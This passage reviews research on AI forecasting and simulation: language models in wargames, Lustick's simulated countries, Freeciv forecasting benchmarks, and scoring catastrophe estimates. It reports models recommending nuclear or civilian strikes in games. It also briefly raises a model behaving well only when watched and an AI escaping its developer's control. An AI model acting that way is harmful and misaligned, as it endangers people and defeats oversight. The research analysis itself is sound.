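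Payne had no human players for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) used four exercises that student teams had already played at American universities. The exercises were about the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Six models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

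In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is little or no better than chance. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time.

Part of the fall may come from the choice of exercises. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so the second set of figures excludes it. Solopova and colleagues also had only one student answer for each decision, so the results don't show how often two student teams would have agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another only slightly more than with the students. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 when the students were included.

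### What more runs measure

Running a game many times precisely measures how often each outcome occurs with one model, prompt and set of rules, but changing any of these can alter those frequencies far more than chance does.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same decision 30 times each. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with a rival that can't retaliate. When neither side was ahead, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 100% of runs. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one, Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 33% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 93%.

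Translating the prompt into Japanese cut Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17%. In a version where the country was already winning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 40% of runs with the ordinary English prompt and in 93% when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English.

With 3,000 runs, a researcher could measure the 93% figure for the balanced contest to within about half a percentage point. But more runs wouldn't help anyone choose between 93% and 17%. A forecaster who gave the two languages equal weight would get 55%, and nothing about a nuclear crisis justifies that weighting. As Chupilkin points out, there is no well-defined population of prompts to sample from. This is the reference class problem again, since every wording defines a slightly different set of reruns.

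Other games show the same dependence on models and rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between pairs of models, the winner used nuclear weapons in 85% of 54 completed matches, which used seven versions of the rules. The share was 78% in matches played after a rule change made each side's base easier to conquer.

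### When the real actors are AI systems

These objections concern how poorly the models substitute for people, but AI systems will also act in the transition, and governments may ask them for advice. Drinkall lists several American defence contracts for language models that help with planning and decisions. For those roles, a game is partly a direct test of the model. An army that plans to use a model as an adviser has good reason to worry if the model keeps recommending nuclear strikes in games, whatever human officers would have done.

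The game is still an imperfect test of what a model would do in a real crisis. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. Sonnet's 93% therefore reflects how it plays a game, and it might refuse to help in a real crisis. A model could also behave worse in reality than in a test, for example if it behaves well only when it suspects someone is watching. Companies replace their models every few months, so the system that advises a government during the transition may be very different from the one in the experiment.

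If rival governments rely on the same few models for advice, some of the missing variety will be realistic. Two governments could receive the same bad advice on the same day, which would be less likely if they had separate human advisers. A simulation should then use copies of one model for the advisers, but it would still need varied players for the leaders who decide whether to follow the advice.

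Nobody appears to have published a large set of simulations in which language models play out the whole transition. Existing prototypes simulate a race between AI companies, but they cover only a few years. As in the human games, a referee would have to decide what AI far beyond human ability could do. If another language model made those rulings, thousands of runs would give a very precise estimate, but it would mostly reflect that model's assumptions.

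A better design might use current models to play the AI systems and advisers, and people to play the heads of government and companies. The models' moves would then be at least partly direct evidence of how AI systems behave, and the leaders would be as varied as the people who played them. But with human players each game would again take hours, so the organiser could run only dozens of games.

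## Tests of simulated forecasts against known outcomes

A frequency from thousands of simulated runs still needs checking against real events. Researchers who simulated British winters could compare their ensemble with measured rainfall. Political modellers can compare their forecasts with later events, but they usually get only one outcome per question. Researchers can also test forecasters inside a simulated world, where they can produce as many outcomes as they like, but they learn only how well the forecasters predict that world.

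### Lustick's simulated countries

Ian Lustick's models represent a country's population as thousands of simulated agents. Each agent has several possible identities, such as Punjabi, Muslim or supporter of the military, and acts on one at a time. It tends to switch when its neighbours do, and random shocks make some identities more attractive, so runs with the same starting position diverge.

The modeller gets a forecast by sorting the finished runs. Lustick arranged about a hundred futures of a simulated Pakistan by the strength of Punjabi secessionism. Punjab, the dominant region, rarely broke away, but was more likely to when Islamists governed together with people who wanted a strong state. In a model of US-friendly governments in the Middle East, Lustick compared 100 pairs of matching futures, one with moderate Israeli-Palestinian violence and one without. The violence weakened support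 for the governments in most pairs but not all.

In 2013 the US government wanted to know whether an election under a neutral caretaker government or one under the ruling Awami League would be better for stability and democracy in Bangladesh. In *Bangladesh in Turmoil*, Riaz (2013) told a congressional committee that the constitution required an election by 24 January 2014, but that the parties had not agreed on who would oversee it.

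Lustick's team simulated many possible futures for the country. The replication files from the University of Pennsylvania include charts of the largest groups in power, which is one way to sort the runs. Outsiders can inspect the model and its output, but can't reproduce the exact results without the larger system that ran it. Lustick and Tetlock's article described three scenarios from the runs, but a memorable scenario could represent 40% of the runs or only 2%. *Reaction* suggests techniques that could have shown how representative the three were and which inputs produced them.

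In the end, the Awami League stayed in charge and held the election without the opposition. The Heritage Foundation's *Bangladesh election backlash threatens economic progress* reports that half the seats were uncontested, turnout fell from 86% in 2008 to between 30% and 35%, and the Awami League won 232 of the 300 seats.

That was one outcome under one of the two arrangements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ensemble had given a 70% chance of an election without the opposition under the Awami League and 20% under a caretaker government. The real election would slightly support the 70% and provide no evidence about the 20%, but the US government needed to know the difference between the two probabilities.

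### What the validation work measured

Modellers can get more outcomes to test against by making a forecast for every country every month. Lustick's slides show such forecasts ordered from least to most probable, with a coloured mark wherever the event happened. If the forecasts are good, most of the marks are at the most probable end. The events included political crises, insurgencies, rebellions, and ethnic or religious violence.

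Lustick also used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For a forecast probability p, the score is

(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Lustick Consulting's *V-SAFT Verification & Validation Report* summarises how the company checked its models. The company wrote six quarterly reports containing its forecasts between August 2012 and December 2013. The summary gives no accuracy figures, but it reports that two political scientists, Allen Hicken and David Faris, found the approach compelling for Egypt, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. Hicken was not fully independent, because he had also written a paper on the Thai model with two of Lustick's colleagues, Alcorn and Garces. In that paper, they based predictions for 2011 on large batches of simulated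 futures.

The team compared its model of Bangladesh, which was not one of the four countries, with real week-to-week changes in hostility. Another study used a simulated Egypt to examine the military takeover of July 2013, a rare event of the kind Lustick wants to forecast. The modellers did this work after the takeover and knew which outcome they were looking for. The abstracts of both studies appear on the same page as Lustick's *Making sense of Social Radar*.

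Lustick's models were also part of a US defence programme that cost $40 million between 2007 and 2011. According to slides from Parus Analytics, its goal was to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70% to 80% accuracy. Such accuracy can be misleading for rare events. If crises occur in 5% of months, someone who never predicts a crisis is right 95% of the time, and someone who always gives a 5% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. That score looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular month, so a model has to beat it to be useful.

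In *Reaction*, Kwakkel and Auping doubt that such scores can validate a political model. They argue that quite different mechanisms can produce the same history, so a model with the wrong mechanisms can still match the past, and that political systems change over time. They would judge a model by how useful planners find it. That may be a reasonable standard for choosing between policies, but planners could find a model useful because it matches what they already believe.

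### A strategy game stopped at turn 60

ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, tests forecasters in simulated worlds. The worlds come from Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Simple computer players control all the civilisations.

The researchers run a game to turn 60 and convert its state into a report with about 300 lines of tables and six maps. In one game, a civilisation called Komi has 19 cities and 261 gold, and two of its four rivals have lost all their territory. The forecaster reads the report and answers questions such as "Will Komi have more than 25 cities at turn 240?" The researchers then continue the game to find the answers. The questions cover seven dates, 30 turns apart, from turn 90 to turn 270.

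Thirty language models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Another 2,310 questions were about amounts, such as how many cities Komi would have. To check whether the models could read the reports, the researchers asked about facts already in them. The nine models they studied most closely made very few mistakes on these questions.

The average Brier scores of those nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The group's average was 0.205 at turn 90, 0.287 at turn 210 and 0.264 at turn 270. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, slightly better than the models' average at the longest range. The error in forecasts of amounts grew almost fivefold between the first date and the last.

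In one trial, ten people answered 24 questions about amounts by dividing their probability among five ranges. Their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154, no better than the 0.152 from giving each range an equal chance.

The test is smaller than it looks, because all 4,655 questions come from just 11 worlds, or about 420 per world. If one civilisation conquers its neighbour at turn 100, that event settles many of the later questions. The test does seem to measure a skill that is useful elsewhere, because models that did well in Freeciv also tended to do well on real-world questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was highest for the nearest date, at 0.63, and only 0.17 at turn 210.

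### Changing one thing and playing on

Researchers can also change one thing in a saved Freeciv game and play on, as in the FOCUS programme. Lee and colleagues changed one civilisation's government to a republic and, in a separate test, gave a civilisation 500 gold. They told the models about the change and scored the models' new forecasts against the changed game.

All nine models improved on their original forecasts when they knew about the change, by between 0.013 and 0.062 on average. As a check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its score stayed about the same (0.165 instead of 0.169). With the real change to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. This shows that the model responded to the change itself rather than to the word "if".

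Each version of the world has only one continuation, so a difference between the two versions could be partly luck. As future work, Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting world many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a game's chance events. They could then score a forecast against how often the event happens instead of against a single yes-or-no outcome.

This would matter most for rare events. If an event's true probability is p and someone forecasts f, the expected Brier score from a single outcome is

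(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. For an event with a true probability of 2%, the expected score is 0.0196 for a perfect forecast, 0.0200 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.0520 for a forecast of 20%. With one outcome per world, the gap between the first two scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 independent worlds. If one world were rerun 1,000 times, the event would happen about 20 times, which would show that it was possible and that 20% was far too high.

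The frequencies would still be those of Freeciv, whose computer players don't adapt as people do.

### When growth stops

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger reported a failure that yes-or-no questions can hide. They asked models to forecast amounts at five levels of probability. For example, a model's 90th percentile is its estimate of the value that the result has a 90% chance of staying below. They scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect calculates a Brier score for every possible threshold and adds them up.

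They then compared the models' accuracy with their general ability, measured by an index that combines many standard tests. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models forecast better.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | up to 210 steps | +0.61 |
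| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The two synthetic tests help explain the pattern. In 50 simulated epidemics, cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw only the rising part. More capable models recognised the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it, but did not lower their 10th percentiles much. When cases fell, the high estimates were far too high. In the other test, growth was linear before a similar drop, and more capable models did better, so a sudden fall alone doesn't cause the problem.

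A comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that both model size and the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant contribute to the error. This training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the simulated epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger one.

On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, more capable models did better (a correlation of +0.45). Two forecasters can get the same score on such a question even if their forecasts differ widely at the high end. Suppose a civilisation has 200 gold and both forecasters give an 80% chance that it will have more than 250 at turn 270. If it ends up with 300, both get a Brier score of 0.04, even if one set the 90th percentile at 1,000 gold and the other at 100,000.

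Knowing what the numbers represented helped the models only sometimes. When the researchers named the country and the start date, the Covid-19 correlation rose to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the data made no difference, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate questions. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

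The results don't show how often models fail this way in practice. Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trend in each had broken. They included every measles season with enough data, but measles outbreaks always peak and decline, so a forecaster who expects growth to stop has an advantage there too. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no clear effect.

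Measuring errors in ordinary units may also exaggerate the pattern. If the true value is 1,000, a forecast of 10,000 is off by 9,000, while a forecast of 100 is off by 900, though both are wrong by a factor of ten. An error score in ordinary units therefore penalizes overestimates of growth more than underestimates. AI forecasters usually plot computing power and time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where these two errors would count equally.

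The finding still matters for AI forecasts, because many measures of AI progress grow exponentially and could slow suddenly after a war over Taiwan or a strict new law. Researchers who ask a language model to forecast such a measure should check its upper estimates separately, even if it does well on ordinary questions. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newest model that Merrill and colleagues tested was Claude Opus 4.6. Later systems may also have improved on exponential trends, but a contest of mostly ordinary questions wouldn't show whether they had.

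### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

AI growth has recently stayed on trend, which is faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

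Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and readers accused Todd of repeating company hype. Todd projected that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September of that year.

This is good evidence that many forecasters' assumptions about speed were wrong, but it doesn't amount to many independent tests. The same models and the same growth in spending raised scores on many benchmarks together, so one unexpectedly fast period could make dozens of forecasts too low. The fastest forecasts also may not remain the most accurate. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again.

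A good record on speed can change a catastrophe estimate, but only through the part that depends on speed. Take the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A forecaster who accepts both figures and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely should say 6%. If recent results raise the chance of rapid progress to 90%, the estimate becomes

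0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%.

The benchmarks justify the increase, but they don't test whether the 2% or the 10% is accurate. Those figures depend on whether AI systems will work against people and whether anyone could stop them, and a model could predict every benchmark score correctly but still be badly wrong about both questions.

Someone who accurately forecast the speed of AI progress isn't necessarily a good judge of the risk of catastrophe. It seems fair to give less weight to a superforecaster's low estimate of that risk if it relied on slow progress. But if accuracy about speed were enough, company leaders would be the best judges of catastrophe, and they have a strong financial interest in the answer. They may have been accurate about their own products because they see the next model before anyone else, which wouldn't tell them whether people can control a much more capable one.

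### What a safe transition would show

Suppose one model gives the transition a 2% chance of catastrophe and another gives it 20%. If the transition ends safely, the first model had given that result a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.80. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one model over the other, is

0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225.

Someone who began with even odds between the models would now favour the first by about 55 to 45. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take 15 independent safe transitions in a row. Distinguishing 2% from 10% to the same standard would take 36.

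A catastrophe would favour the 20% model over the 2% model by 10 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than a safe outcome would provide. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to use that evidence. People could score the forecasts only after a safe outcome, which would give the 2% model a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 20% model a score of 0.04. The 2% model's score would be a hundred times better, even though a safe outcome is very weak evidence for it. A forecaster who cared only about reputation would therefore have a reason to give a low number whatever the real risk.

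Scores for long-range political forecasts can depend heavily on which possible history happened. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

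Tetlock and colleagues avoided outcomes that were too rare to score. They chose types of change that happened in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and asked about many countries. A forecast of catastrophe in a single AI transition is harder to score because the outcome is rare and there is only one case.

Testing a risk model on smaller failures, as Ord and colleagues suggest, could also help to choose between rival models. Suppose the 20% model gives a 60% chance that some AI system escapes its developer's control for at least a week in the next five years, and the 2% model gives a 15% chance. An escape in that time would favour the 20% model by 4 to 1, while no escape would favour the 2% model by about 2 to 1 (0.85 to 0.40). Either result would be more informative than a safe end to the transition and would come early enough to use. But counting escapes would not help if the models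 differed only on whether people could recover from a much more capable system.
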